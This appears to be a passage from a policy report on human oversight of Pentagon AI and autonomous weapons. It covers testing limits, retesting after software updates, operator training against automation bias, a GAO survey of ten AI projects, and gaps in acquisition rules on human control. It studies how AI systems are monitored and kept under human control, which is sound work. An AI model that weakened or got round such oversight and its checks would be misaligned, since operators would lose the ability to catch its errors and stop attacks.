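After 30 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 trials without a failure, and even then the result applies only to conditions like those of the test.

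A software update can invalidate earlier test results. Suppose one truck in 100 is a drilling truck, and the old software wrongly marks 2% of all trucks and 5% of drilling trucks. An update halves the overall rate to 1% but raises the rate for drilling trucks to 40%, which puts their crews in eight times as much danger. Developers should repeat the earlier tests, including those for known weaknesses, after every update and keep the old version in use until the new one passes.

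Retesting may also be necessary when the software hasn't changed but the conditions have, for example if the enemy uses a different truck or the munition moves from desert to farmland. A central office can't always monitor such changes, because some weapons operate for long periods without a network connection.

These tests delay new weapons, which hurts troops who need them. Poor testing rules can also cause delays. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations to improve the Pentagon's testing policies, partly so troops could get weapons sooner, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025).

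### Operator and commander training

Commanders have a great deal to judge before they use an autonomous weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal. The commander must consider:

- how the weapon's range, accuracy and explosive power compare with those of weapons that people operate, and whether civilians may be nearby
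- whether it can comply with the law of war in that particular place
- whether the mission may need closer human supervision
- whether staff could deactivate it immediately
- whether the enemy could tamper with it or take it over
- how well its operators are trained

A rule can make the commander responsible for all six questions, but the commander needs training to be able to answer them. The most useful training covers how the weapon fails. An operator who has seen the software confuse drilling trucks with radars will look for a drill pipe before approving an attack.

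Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University, similarly says in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) that service members need to recognise when it may be inappropriate to hand a decision to a machine, and not simply defer to it.

Training can also have the opposite effect, as it did with the Patriot crews. Exercises should therefore include false identifications that the operators don't know about in advance. This takes time from other training and will make some operators sometimes hesitate over a real target.

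### Ten Pentagon AI projects

GAO's October 2026 survey, which asked ten military services, commands and agencies about one AI project each, gives some idea of whether the Pentagon builds such measures into its projects. The ten included the DIA and the NGA, which supplies some of Maven's image-recognition models. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the fullest breakdown of the answers.

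| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some and four had not |
| Requirements that matched the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI | Four said there were none |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven expected it and three did not know |
| Bodies to oversee AI | Nine had established them in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up |

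The three officials who didn't know about monitoring are a particular concern, because without monitoring nobody may notice that a model needs retesting. The answers from the four who had identified no risks are harder to interpret, because their projects may have been harmless or at an early stage, or nobody may have looked for risks.

Ten projects are a small part of the 378 AI uses that GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports across the department as of February 2026, and officials thought the true total was probably higher. The survey also predates Hegseth's strategy of January 2026, which called for an "AI-first" force. It ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, although GAO updated its project descriptions until March 2026. Above all, the published answers describe committees, guidance and monitoring, but don't show whether an operator could understand a recommendation or stop an attack.

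The central bodies that should help these projects have been weak. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI remained incomplete. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Military Times reports that officials from four parts of the department described difficulties in that period that more collaboration could have eased. Six of the ten organisations in the survey said sharing resources and good practice would help them apply the principles. According to Bot Mutiny, the Marine Corps said the responsible AI tools weren't available on classified systems, where much targeting work takes place.

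The council still has no charter setting out its members' responsibilities. Don Bacon, a Republican congressman, told a hearing in May 2025 that the department often had "too little clarity in who is responsible for what". Tracing fails when responsibility is unclear, because each office can assume that another one understands the system.

In August 2025 the Pentagon moved its chief AI office, which oversees responsible AI, under the official in charge of research and engineering. The office had previously reported directly to the deputy defence secretary. The move may bring it closer to the engineers, but it also puts a layer of management between the office and the department's leaders.

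### Oversight in software acquisition

The Pentagon buys most of its custom software through the Software Acquisition Pathway. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined whether the pathway's rules include guidance for project teams on handling AI. They imagined a program that combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a person, who makes the final decision. They then followed it through the planning stage and compared it with ordinary flight-planning software.

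The assessment rated the rules' guidance at each step as explicit, partial or absent on five subjects, including human oversight. The pathway handled cybersecurity and incremental development well, but its guidance was weak or missing on training data, tracing a model's history, and when to retrain a model whose performance has declined.

A project team must write strategies for acquisition, testing, cybersecurity and product support, but not for human oversight. Lugo and Davis found the controls for human oversight scattered across supplemental guidance instead of built into the documents and decisions that a project has to complete. Each office therefore relies on its own interpretation.

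The study analyses rules, and its ratings depend on Lugo and Davis's judgement. It doesn't show that any real project neglected oversight, since a careful team can include oversight in the test strategy. Weapons also have to comply with Directive 3000.09, which isn't among the main documents they list. But the directive excludes software that only recommends targets, so the gap in the rules matters most for systems like Maven, whose users depend on the design of the screen and the review process.

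Lugo and Davis recommend a branch of the pathway for AI and changes to the existing documents. One useful change would be to require the team on every targeting project to state who approves a target, what evidence that person sees, how long they have to answer and what happens if they don't. This requirement should apply during planning, because some of the answers affect the hardware. A munition that waits for consent needs a more reliable link and enough battery to keep circling, and engineers can't easily add either after they have built it.
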